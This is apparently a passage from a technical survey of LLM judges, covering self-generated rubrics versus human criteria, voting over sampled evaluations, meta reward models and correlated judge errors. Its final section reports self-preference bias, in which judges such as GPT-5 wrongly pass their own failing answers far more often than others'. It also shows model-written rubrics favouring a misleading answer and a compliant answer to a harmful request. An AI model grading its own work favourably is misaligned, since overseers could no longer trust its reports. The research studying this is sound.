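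A judge that writes a rubric can still get these pairs wrong. The 32B version of RM-R1 writes a weighted rubric for chat requests but got only 38.9% of the chat pairs right. *RubricBench* groups it with the judges that don't use rubrics, which makes rubrics look better than they would if it were grouped with the judges that do. FARE, a fine-tuned 20B judge that writes no rubric, scored 54.5 overall, almost the same as GPT-5.1 with its own criteria.

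The case for self-written criteria is stronger if the judge without criteria also reasoned before its verdict. The paper describes that condition as having no explicit reasoning, but the printed prompt instructs the judge to compare the answers and reason before choosing. If the team used that prompt, the gain from criteria can't come merely from writing something before the verdict.

### The plan or the reasoning?

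EvalPlanner's experiments don't show whether its plans help or whether any reasoning would work as well. J1, Whitehouse and colleagues' judge, comes closer to an answer because it started from the same Llama models and trained on the same set of about 22,000 synthetic pairs. The main difference is that J1 trains with GRPO instead of EvalPlanner's DPO.

J1 writes out its thoughts and then names the better answer. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Each pair in a training batch appears in both orders, to discourage position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one 8B version with instructions simply to think, and another with instructions to write an evaluation plan, carry it out and give a verdict, as in EvalPlanner.

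| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B, asked to plan | J1 8B, asked to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 55.5 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| PPE, checkable tasks | 53.0 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 44.3 | 42.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Average | 55.9 | 61.7 | 61.5 |

The two versions of J1 differ by only 0.2 points on average. The planning version leads on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, but only by about eight and four pairs respectively. Both versions are well ahead of EvalPlanner, so the training method mattered much more than the request for a plan. At 70B, J1's average lead over EvalPlanner shrinks to 1.8 points (74.1 against 72.3), and EvalPlanner is slightly ahead on RewardBench.

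The judge that was only asked to think started writing criteria and reference answers anyway, and it rechecked its findings. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, its reasoning tended to be richer than that of the judge given the planning prompt. The experiment therefore compares criteria written on request with criteria that arise during reasoning, and it doesn't show that criteria are useless. Testing the criteria themselves would require training a judge that reasons at the same length but never states a standard.

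DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-8B had no training as a judge, but it learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It beats the 8B EvalPlanner on the checkable half of PPE, 58.4 to 53.0, and is slightly ahead on RM-Bench, but it loses by 9 points on RewardBench. On tasks with a right answer, general reasoning skill seems to help more than a trained habit of planning.

### What the models' criteria leave out

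The much larger gap in *RubricBench* is between a judge's own criteria and human ones. It can arise, for example, with a request for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". No short program can do this. The human rubric requires an answer to acknowledge this, state which subset of SQL it supports, and implement that subset.

The model's rubric requires complete coverage. It also specifies a parsing library and a design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. One answer provides a partial converter but describes it as complete. The other states that full coverage isn't feasible and proposes a limited version. The misleading answer wins under the model's rubric because the honest one loses marks for being incomplete.

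Elsewhere, the paper describes two answers to the same request as in this example. One answer's code doesn't compile, and the other is a skeleton with comments where the conversion should be. The team counts choosing the skeleton as a mistake there. If the example uses the same pair, the answer that was honest about its scope contained very little working code, and a reasonable person could have preferred either one.

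Another request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric favors an answer that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% and calculates the savings. Many users would be happy with a calculation that states its assumption, so this case partly reflects the annotators' taste.

The models' criteria fail most clearly on safety. Gemini-3-Flash got 25.3% of the safety pairs right with its own criteria and 91.3% with the human ones. In one case, a user asks for graphic, fetishistic content about a real celebrity. The human rubric calls for a refusal, while the model's rubric checks for the requested details, so the answer that complies wins. The rubric-writing prompt makes this more likely, because it tells the model to extract every constraint in the instruction, and those constraints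 don't include whether the instruction should be followed at all.

### How much of the gap is real?

*RubricBench* also used a model to match each generated criterion with the human list. Rubrics from the prompt used for the main table recovered 47.5% of the human criteria, while 72.6% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. The paper misleadingly calls the 72.6% a hallucination rate.

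These rubrics contain 15.4 criteria on average, while a typical human list has about five. If each human criterion matched exactly one generated criterion, about two thirds of the generated ones would still be unmatched. Matching is also strict, since two criteria match only if they would accept essentially the same answers. For the wine stain question, "warns against hot water" would count as a hallucination if the annotators hadn't thought of it.

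For a fairer measurement in the paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each criterion was for the request. It put 17.9% of the models' criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of the human criteria. Models do write a larger share of useless criteria than people, but that share is closer to a fifth than to three quarters.

The accuracy gap is more robust. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and got 92% right with the human criteria but only 61% with Gemini's. Gemini got 83% and 54%. Using Gemini's criteria instead of the human ones therefore lowered accuracy about as much for people as for the model. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so we don't know whether Gemini's criteria were worse for them than none.

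Three features of the benchmark still make the gap look larger than it would be elsewhere. The team selected many requests because they had clear explicit or implicit requirements, then told the annotators to write those requirements down, so a human checklist is most likely to decide the verdict on requests like these. The human checklists also took much more work than the models' checklists, with two drafts and a review. Finally, an annotator writing criteria for a mathematics problem can solve it first, so a human criterion may supply the correct answer as well as a standard.

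These objections don't explain away a difference of 22 to 28 points. Even two human criteria, picked at random from each list, raised Gemini-3-Flash's score to 75.4. But human criteria aren't automatically a gold standard. *Rubricon* (2026) reviewed the expert rubrics in many datasets before using any as a reference, and excluded many of the datasets. It uses RubricBench's pairs for their preference labels.

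### Physicians' criteria and a sign error

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compares generated rubrics with those that physicians wrote for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful behavior. A judge scores an answer by adding up the points for every criterion it meets and dividing by the sum of all the positive points.

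Prompted without examples, Qwen3-14B tended to write sensible but generic rubrics. They missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the model's own criteria had no close match among the physicians'. Adding rubrics from similar questions to the prompt reduced both figures to about 41%.

For one question, from someone in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit, the physicians' criteria cover how to arrange a transfer with the staff and what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first. Under the model's vaguer rubric, an answer should recommend a prompt transfer and list danger signs. A more serious fault than the vagueness is that five of the rubric's ten criteria deduct points for good behavior, such as −5 for an answer that avoids suggesting home treatment of complications.

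An answer that meets all ten criteria gains 17 points and loses 17, for a total of zero. It would score higher if it also advised the patient to wait for hours. Rubric mistakes like this could explain why the average score was −0.035 under the prompted rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians'. The average rose to 0.397 when the model was given 20 example rubrics for randomly chosen questions, which may have helped partly by showing it how to use negative points.

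Dhole and Agichtein also tested human criteria at different levels of detail. Judges were best at picking a physician's answer over a bad one when they had criteria specific to the question. Broader criteria often produced ties because both answers met them. But the test favors question-specific criteria. A model wrote the bad answers to satisfy the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions, which makes them especially easy to identify with criteria specific to the actual question.

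The result is similar for grading students' short answers. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), replacing human rubrics with generated ones didn't consistently preserve accuracy. The generated rubrics contained more examples and clearer contrasts between grades, but a model that doesn't know what a teacher wanted to test can easily emphasize the wrong thing.

### Consistent scores and correct scores

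A judge may apply its criteria consistently and still be wrong. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote general criteria, such as "coherence" or "engagement", for each of four tasks and then scored texts by them. The rubrics above, by contrast, are specific to one request.

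To measure consistency, they had each model score the texts twice, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and correlated the two sets of scores. They did the same with human-defined criteria, and also correlated those scores with human ratings. The table shows averages over the five models. Its last column uses the scores given without worked examples.

| Task | Consistency, own criteria | Consistency, human criteria | Agreement with people, human criteria |
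|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (USR) | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Chat answers (HelpSteer2) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Biomedical summaries (SumPubMed) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The models' scores follow human ratings closely for dialogue but hardly at all for biomedical summaries, where the models also aren't very consistent with themselves. A reader can tell from the text alone whether a reply in a conversation is engaging, but needs to know the subject to judge whether a summary covers a paper's important findings.

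Results on news summaries show that relying on consistency is risky. The models are more consistent on this task than on any other when they use their own criteria, yet their agreement with human ratings is weak. That agreement was measured with human criteria, so it doesn't directly show how accurate the models' own criteria are.

Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own criteria more effectively than human ones. Their figures don't support this very well, because average consistency is higher with the human criteria on three of the four tasks.

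The researchers also gave one model's criteria to the others. On dialogue, models using Llama's criteria agreed well, with intraclass correlations between 0.73 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. On biomedical summaries, these correlations were all below 0.2. So sharing a criterion such as "accuracy" doesn't make judges agree when they can't reliably tell what is accurate.

### Does training the writer narrow the gap?

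Most trained rubric writers learn from preference labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, trained one on requests alone, after a fine-tuning stage with about 207,000 example rubrics. For each request, the writer produces eight rubrics. A fixed model writes one answer guided by each rubric, and then scores every answer under every rubric. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of answer $i$ under rubric $j$, $P_j$ is the highest score that rubric allows, and $m$ is the number of valid rubrics, the main reward for rubric $i$ is

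$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}.$$

A good rubric should lead to an answer that also does well under the other rubrics. For the wine stain question, a rubric that covers only friendliness would lead to a friendly answer that may leave out hot water and so would score low under most of the other rubrics. Smaller rewards favor criteria that distinguish between the answers and don't duplicate one another.

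This method can reinforce a mistake that most of the rubrics share. Suppose seven of the eight rubrics for the SQL request require complete coverage, and the eighth requires an honest statement of the answer's limits. The answer written under the eighth rubric will admit that it is incomplete, so it will score poorly under the other seven. Training will then make the model less likely to write the eighth rubric, even though it is the best one.

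Chen and colleagues tested their rubric-writing models on 700 requests in health, finance, law and research, each with an expert rubric. They ranked eight answers to each request under the generated rubric and under the expert one, and compared the rankings.

| Rubric writer | Rank correlation with experts | Pairs in the same order | Rubric length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-14B | 0.46 | 61% | 1,266 |
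| GenRubric-8B | 0.45 | 61% | 1,253 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.43 | 58% | 647 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.41 | 54% | 511 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 0.26 | 35% | 188 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 0.24 | 31% | 144 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.21 | 40% | 232 |

Training improved the small models considerably. For the 8B model, the correlation rose from 0.17 in the base version to 0.32 with fine-tuning and 0.45 with reinforcement learning. The last figure is slightly above GPT-5.2's but still far below the experts'.

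The older trained rubric writers are probably better than their scores here suggest. Liu and colleagues built Rubric-RM, and Xu and colleagues built Rubric-ARM, for judges that compare two answers directly, but this test adds up yes/no verdicts for each answer separately. Short rubrics produce many ties under this scoring, and the scores well below 50% suggest that a tie counts as a failure. GenRubric's long rubrics have an advantage because they produce fewer ties.

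The agreement is also weaker among good answers. On only the three answers that the expert rubric ranked highest, GenRubric-8B's correlation fell to 0.21 and GPT-5.2's to 0.17. Much of the agreement in the main test therefore comes from telling strong answers from weak ones, which is easier. On professional fields absent from the training data, GenRubric-14B's correlation was 0.33 and GPT-5.2's was 0.19.

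Training can also make verdicts less accurate. Dhole and Agichtein trained Qwen3-14B using GRPO, with a reward based mainly on similarity to the physicians' criteria. The criteria became more similar, but the correlation between the resulting scores and the physicians' scores fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Retrieving rubrics for similar questions, with no training, raised the correlation to as much as 0.55. Criteria that resemble an expert's don't necessarily lead to the same scores. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives a related example in which one of two rubrics looks better when their texts are compared, but the other leads to a better answer.

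The best result on RubricBench comes from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026). With the same judge, its method scored 82.8, compared with 59.0 for self-generated rubrics and 83.1 for human ones. The method matched or slightly beat human rubrics on instruction following and chat but remained behind on safety. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored only 60.3 with its own rubrics. So the gap *RubricBench* measured between self-generated and human rubrics is mostly a weakness of ordinary prompting, and automatic methods can produce criteria that work almost as well as human ones on these pairs.

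### Which tasks and which judges benefit

The results for DeepSeek-v3.2, the judge that gained most on *RubricBench*, differ sharply by task.

| Task | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Instruction following | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Code | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| STEM | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Safety | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |

The judge gained 35 points on chat, where it had been right barely a quarter of the time, and this accounts for about two thirds of its overall gain. Listing what the user asked for probably reduces the influence of length and polish on its verdicts. The judge gained 31 points on instruction following, where its own criteria fell only about 8 points short of the human ones because the request already contains most of what a rubric needs. GPT-4o-mini also gained the most on chat, 11 points, and no more than 4 points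 on anything else.

On STEM questions, the judge's own criteria didn't help. Like DeepSeek-GRM, the judge probably couldn't identify the correct result. For such questions, working out a solution or reasoning longer is more useful than writing a rubric.

On safety, the judge scored no better with its own criteria than with none, while human-written criteria raised its score by more than 60 points. Developers could get some of this benefit without having a person write a rubric for every request, by adding a fixed criterion about whether the request calls for a refusal and letting the judge write the rest.

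A judge's gain from writing its own criteria seems to depend less on its general ability than on how easily appearances mislead it. The five judges that scored above 50% without criteria gained about 3 points on average, even on pairs chosen to be difficult. Small judges also risk writing worse rubrics and then following them, as one of Kawabata and Sugawara's two 8B judges did.

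## Sampling many sets of criteria and combining the verdicts

A judge that writes a poor set of criteria may write a better one if it runs again. DeepSeek-GRM therefore runs up to 32 times on the same question and answers. Each run produces its own principles, critique and scores, and the method then combines the scores.

In the wine stain example, the principles from one run may emphasize brevity, while those from another emphasize covering different fabrics. Neither list is complete, and Liu and colleagues argue that many lists together reflect the relevant considerations more accurately. Repeated runs also help with simple mistakes, such as miscounting items, because most runs won't make the same mistake.

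Running a scalar model repeatedly can't help, because its output never varies, and it helps a semi-scalar model only slightly. Liu and colleagues tested a semi-scalar judge whose critiques varied a lot between runs while its separate numerical score barely changed. Averaging eight runs raised the judge's overall benchmark score from 68.5 to 68.8.

### Votes, sums and a filter

A pairwise judge names a winner in each run, so the natural way to combine $k$ runs is a majority vote. If $\hat{y}_j$ is the winner in run $j$, the final choice is

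$$\hat{y}^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_j = y],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-GRM gives every answer a score from 1 to 10, so its developers add up the scores instead. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in run $j$, its total is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Eight runs give totals from 8 to 80, so two answers are much less likely to tie than in a single run.

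The third method adds a meta reward model, a second model that scores each of the judge's evaluations. Only the evaluations with the highest meta scores, by default the top half, count towards the totals.

These methods can disagree. Suppose three runs compare the short wine stain answer with the long one:

| Run | Short answer | Long answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | short |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | long |
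| 3 | 7 | 6 | short |
| Sum of all three | 19 | 20 | long |
| Sum without run 2 | 14 | 12 | short |

The short answer wins the majority vote by two runs to one, but the long answer has the higher total score because its three-point margin in run 2 is larger than the short answer's two one-point margins combined. If the meta reward model drops run 2, the short answer wins again.

Summing the scores is the better method if a large margin means that the judge has found something important. But DeepSeek-GRM's training rewards only the correct order of the scores, so it doesn't teach the judge to give large margins only in clear cases. In run 2, the judge may have found a real fault in the short answer or just written an odd principle.

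Liu and colleagues report an actual vote by three runs on two JavaScript programs that compute a number sequence. The first program adds an extra term, and the second is correct. One run wrongly found a mistake in both and scored each 8. The other two preferred the correct program, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so it won with a total score of 27 to 20. The meta reward model gave the tied evaluation −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7.

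The team shuffles the answers before each run. Without shuffling, a judge that favors the first answer would favor the same one every time, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that this bias can skew the majority no matter how many runs there are. With shuffling, the bias favors different answers in different runs, so combining the votes can cancel it out.

### What voting adds to DeepSeek-GRM

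The next table shows the 27B judge's results, with the team's scalar model in the last row.

| Method | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable tasks | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One sampled run | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 runs | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
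| 32 runs, meta model keeps 16 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| 32 runs, meta model keeps 8 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 32 runs, meta model keeps 1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, plain voting over 32 sampled runs scores 71.0, which is 1.1 points more than a single run with greedy decoding (69.9). Going from 8 runs to 32 adds only 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain of 3.1 points because they compare voting with a single sampled run, which scores 67.9. That is a weak baseline because the randomness of sampling lowers accuracy, and a developer who could use only one run would choose greedy decoding.

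The choice of baseline also affects the team's claim that their training makes a judge benefit more from sampling. Eight runs add 2.7 points to the full method and 1.5 to the version with only the first training stage when compared with one sampled run, but 0.7 and 0.5 when compared with greedy decoding. An ordinary pairwise judge that the team trained from the same base model did not improve, scoring 67.8 with greedy decoding and 67.6 with eight votes.

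The judge without principles scored 67.5 with greedy decoding and 68.0 with eight runs. That gain of 0.5 is nearly as large as the 0.7 gained with principles. Writing principles makes the judge more accurate, but there is little evidence that the gain from voting comes from variation in the principles. The critiques and scores vary too, and that may be enough to produce the gain. Comparing eight runs that share one list of principles with eight runs that each write their own would show how much varying the principles adds.

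Voting helped more when the judge rated answers one at a time. On ReaLMistake, a test of finding errors in single answers, eight runs raised the judge's result from 72.2 to 74.4. The test measures how well the judge's scores rank the answers, and a single run can give each answer only one of ten scores.

### The meta reward model as a second judge

The meta reward model is a scalar model, also built on Gemma-2-27B, trained to predict whether an evaluation is correct. An evaluation counts as correct if its verdict is right, so one with bad principles and a lucky verdict is still a positive example. With 32 runs, the meta reward model adds 1.8 points, more than plain voting adds to greedy decoding. With eight runs it reaches 72.0, which is better than 32 runs without it.

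The model's input contains the question and the answers as well as the evaluation, so it can judge which answer is better and approve the evaluations that agree. If it does, the method is partly a scalar judge choosing among a generative judge's verdicts.

The results fit this suspicion. As the meta model keeps fewer evaluations, it has more influence on the verdict, and accuracy moves towards the scalar model's. Accuracy on checkable tasks rises from 63.2 to 64.7 and then 65.2, while the scalar model scores 66.7. On RMB, where the scalar model is weak, accuracy falls from 70.3 to 69.1 and then 65.2. Keeping half the evaluations seems to work well because it combines two judges with different strengths. A simple control would be to add the scalar model's scores to those of one greedy evaluation, which would take far less compute than 32 runs.

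On checkable tasks, plain voting raised the score only from 59.8 to 60.4. If the judge can't solve a problem, it usually can't solve it on the next attempt either. The meta model brought the score to 63.2, but about two thirds of its contribution came from a 9.4-point gain on one of the five tests, IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions. It added less than one point each on mathematics, graduate-level science and code, and on code the judge still did no better than guessing.

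### Sampling compared with a larger model

Liu and colleagues also claim that sampling can improve a judge more than making the model larger. On RewardBench, the 27B judge scored 88.5 with 32 runs, and 89.8 with eight runs and the meta model. A 671B version scored 88.4 with one run.

But the 671B version had no reinforcement learning, and it learned from about 50,000 sampled evaluations, while the 27B judge had 186,000. A fairer comparison would use the 27B judge without reinforcement learning, which scored only 85.3 with eight runs. The original comparison shows that a small judge with full training can match a large one with partial training, but not that sampling makes up for size.

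The larger model also needs less computation than its size suggests. It is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Gemma uses all 27 billion. For texts of equal length, 32 runs of the small judge need roughly 23 times as much computation as one run of the large one, though the large model needs far more memory.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) compared the price of sampling a judge more times with that of using a larger model. They work at Composo AI, which sells evaluation software. On RewardBench 2, excluding its section on ties, their judges scored each of the four answers to a request separately, using a fixed prompt and no self-written criteria. The researchers then averaged the scores over the runs.

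| Judge | Runs | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4 | 0.4 |

Eight runs of the mini model cost slightly more than one run of the full model and were 7.5 points more accurate. This result is much better evidence for sampling than the 671B comparison, because the models are from the same family and the costs are nearly equal.

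However, much of the gain may come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham count every tie as an error, and eight runs of the full model cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the right answer and one other, breaking ties by coin flip would have raised the two scores to about 81.9 and 83.8, and sampling would have gained only 2 points. Some of the ties probably didn't include the right answer, so the true gain is likely to be higher.

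Using the judge's probabilities, as Rubric-ARROW does, gives finer scores with less compute. A 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 average to 7.4 after a single run. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this average was more accurate than the judge's most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. But if a judge writes criteria first, the probabilities only reflect its uncertainty after one particular list, so they can't show whether another list would have led to a different score.

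### More rubrics or better ones?

If self-written criteria fall short mostly because of random variation, sampling more of them should bring a judge closer to its accuracy with human criteria. *RubricBench* tested this with two judges on its difficult pairs. It separately varied the number of sampled rubrics, the number of human criteria, and the number of times a model revised its own rubric.

| What changed | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
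|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 32 sampled rubrics | 48.0 → 46.8 | flat, between 56.7 and 57.5 |
| From 2 to 8 human criteria | 64.5 → 72.7 | 75.4 → 85.3 |
| Successive rounds of revision | 46.7 → 46.4 → 45.7 | 58.0 → 58.6 → 58.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's 1.2-point loss could be chance, but using eight times as many rubrics clearly didn't help, and neither did revising a rubric. Two human criteria helped far more than 32 generated rubrics.

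The human row measures something different from the other rows. The team took finished lists, removed criteria at random and then put them back, so each added criterion was one that experts had already chosen as essential. The rise shows how much a missing criterion can worsen the results, but not how much a model could gain by writing for longer.

C2's lead over a judge without rubrics that voted across more runs also favors better rubrics over more votes.

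### Errors that voting can't remove

Averaging reduces errors that differ from run to run. The runs on any one pair are independent draws from the same judge, so the vote tends toward the verdict that judge reaches most often. A majority of nine runs is right 73% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

The judge's average accuracy isn't enough to tell which of these effects will dominate. Suppose each run is right 90% of the time on 60 of 100 pairs and 40% of the time on the other 40. One run gets 70 pairs right on average. A vote over very many runs gets all of the first 60 right and all of the other 40 wrong, so accuracy falls to 60%.

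Majority voting makes the verdict less reliable when most runs omit the same important criterion. Suppose one answer to the wine stain question is neatly laid out but recommends hot water, which can set the stain. In four runs out of five, the judge writes principles about clarity and detail and prefers this answer. In the fifth, it writes a principle about damage to the fabric and rejects the answer. A single run then has a 20% chance of being right, but a majority of nine has a 2% chance, because the runs that include the fabric principle are usually outvoted.

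Adding up the scores might still give the right verdict if the run that flagged the hot water took off enough points. A meta reward model might also correct the verdict if its training covered stains. Another option is to pool the principles into one list before judging, but that list would also contain every bad principle. If none of the runs mentions hot water, no method of combining them will help unless the meta reward model supplies that information.

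This probably explains why sampling worked slightly better for DeepSeek-GRM than in the *RubricBench* test. The judge's usual verdict is often wrong on *RubricBench*'s deliberately misleading pairs, whereas ordinary benchmarks contain more pairs on which the judge is usually right but sometimes wrong.

Votes on single criteria follow the same pattern. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human decisions on whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work met one human-written criterion. Voting improved the judges' accuracy, mostly within the first three to five votes. The errors that remained after that were ones each judge made consistently.

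Combining verdicts helps even less when the judge is very consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B scored each answer three times with the same rubric and had an exact consistency of 97.3%. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, at 92.3%, but its scores agreed better with human ratings.

### Combining different judges

A second judge might not repeat the first one's mistakes, but different judges' errors still overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges are wrong on the same pairs. Among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. By the formula given earlier for correlated criteria, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would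 provide less evidence than five independent ones.

Two copies of a judge that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Adding the second copy to a group increased the group's effective size by 0.11 judges. Repeated runs of one trained judge have even more in common than these copies, since they use the same weights.

Better judges didn't make more independent errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each got 91% to 93% of a set of RewardBench 2 pairs right, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs. On a set of safety pairs, the three averaged 71% individually, and their majority vote was right on 68%.

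On research reports, three leading models made the same mistakes several times as often as chance would predict, which weakens the case for mixed panels. Peng and colleagues describe the overlap between the models' errors, 16.1%, as surprisingly low. But each model was wrong on only about 7% of the criteria, and if their errors were independent, about 4% of the combined errors would be shared.

Weighting votes by confidence, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes, doesn't help if the judges confidently make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of rubric judge had been confidently wrong. Language-model judges gave the same answer as that judge in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), where about 50% would be expected. Human raters had disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements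 with the label.

### Reasoning, cost and latency

A developer can also use the extra computation for one longer evaluation. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length but was not trained as a judge, on 300 RewardBench pairs. It scored 95.6 on reasoning questions and 73.3 on safety. DeepSeek-GRM, with 32 runs on the full benchmark, scored 86.9 and 90.0. Long reasoning seems to help when the judge has to solve a problem, which is where voting helps least.

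Long reasoning and repeated sampling can work together. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents judges that reason at length before comparing two answers. Taking a majority vote over eight runs of each comparison helped them pick better solutions to mathematics problems. Lail and Markham switched reasoning off in their tests and note that it might replace some of the benefit of sampling. None of these experiments compares one long evaluation with several short ones at the same total number of tokens, so it isn't clear which is the better use of a fixed budget.

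Eight runs of GPT-5.4 for one verdict cost only five times as much as one run, because the provider charges for the input once. Lail and Markham got about 70% of the benefit from the first three runs. They also added a fixed sentence to the prompt stating what matters for that type of request. This raised accuracy by 3.0 points with one run and 2.1 points with eight, at almost no cost.

Running the evaluations in parallel keeps the delay close to that of a single run, as Liu and colleagues point out, but each run adds computation. Suppose a developer needs rewards for eight answers to each of 1,000 requests. A scalar model outputs one number for each of the 8,000 answers. DeepSeek-GRM can read all eight answers to a request together, but with 32 runs per request it writes 32,000 evaluations.

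Judging each criterion separately can cost even more. With 20 criteria and five votes on each, checking one answer takes 100 calls to the judge. Putting several criteria in one call saves money, and in Peng and colleagues' tests on research reports it changed accuracy only slightly. On the much longer records of coding agents, every judge lost accuracy, often more than ten points, once a call contained four or five criteria.

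Liu and colleagues suggest saving computation by writing the principles in advance for a query and a set of answers, and storing them. During training, a model keeps producing new answers, so a writer that sees only the query, like Rubric-RM's, would save much more because its principles could be reused.

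## Whether written criteria make a verdict easier to audit

Voting can't remove a mistake that a judge makes in nearly every run, so somebody has to find and correct it. Written criteria ought to help, because they break a verdict into parts that a person can check. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a rubric makes a reward "decomposed and auditable rather than a scalar to be trusted".

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the wine stain question, one of which recommends hot water. The judge writes that the hot-water answer is clearer and more detailed, that both methods are safe for the shirt, and that the hot-water answer therefore wins. An auditor might want to know four things about this text.

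| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the criteria relevant? | An expert's view of what a good answer needs |
| Is each criterion-level verdict true? | The answers, checked by a person, a program or an independent judge |
| Does the overall verdict follow from them? | A stated rule for combining the criterion-level verdicts |
| Did the criteria cause the verdict? | An experiment that changes the criteria and observes the verdict |

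Here the criteria are relevant and the overall verdict follows from the findings, but the finding on safety is false, since hot water can set the stain. An auditor who knows about stains can spot this error by reading the text, but can't tell from it what caused the verdict. A judge that preferred the hot-water answer for its neat layout could have written the same text.

### Checking relevance

A model's rubric is hard to compare with an expert's because strict matching, as in *RubricBench*, rejects sensible criteria that the expert didn't list.

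*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares the effects of criteria instead of their wording. A model edits an answer so that it passes or fails one criterion, and the method then checks whether the results change for any criteria in another rubric. Suppose an edit adds "test a hidden patch first" to an answer about removing a wine stain, and the expert criterion "avoids damaging the fabric" goes from fail to pass. The two criteria then match, although they share no words. If no expert criterion changes in the same direction, the generated one counts as irrelevant. The same procedure can find duplicate criteria within a single rubric. The method relies on the expert's rubric being complete, so a good criterion that the expert forgot would count as irrelevant.

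Unnecessary criteria do the most harm when they are also strict. In a sample from *RubricBench*, 13.7% of the model-written criteria were both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human-written ones.

### False findings on clear criteria

A relevant criterion is little help if the judge is wrong about whether an answer meets it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges get this right, using criteria that a program can check. These were instructions from IFEval, such as a ban on commas, and unit tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

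Twelve models wrote answers and then judged their own and one another's. The researchers counted how often each judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. They then divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval |
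|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77% | 1.03 | 1.08 |
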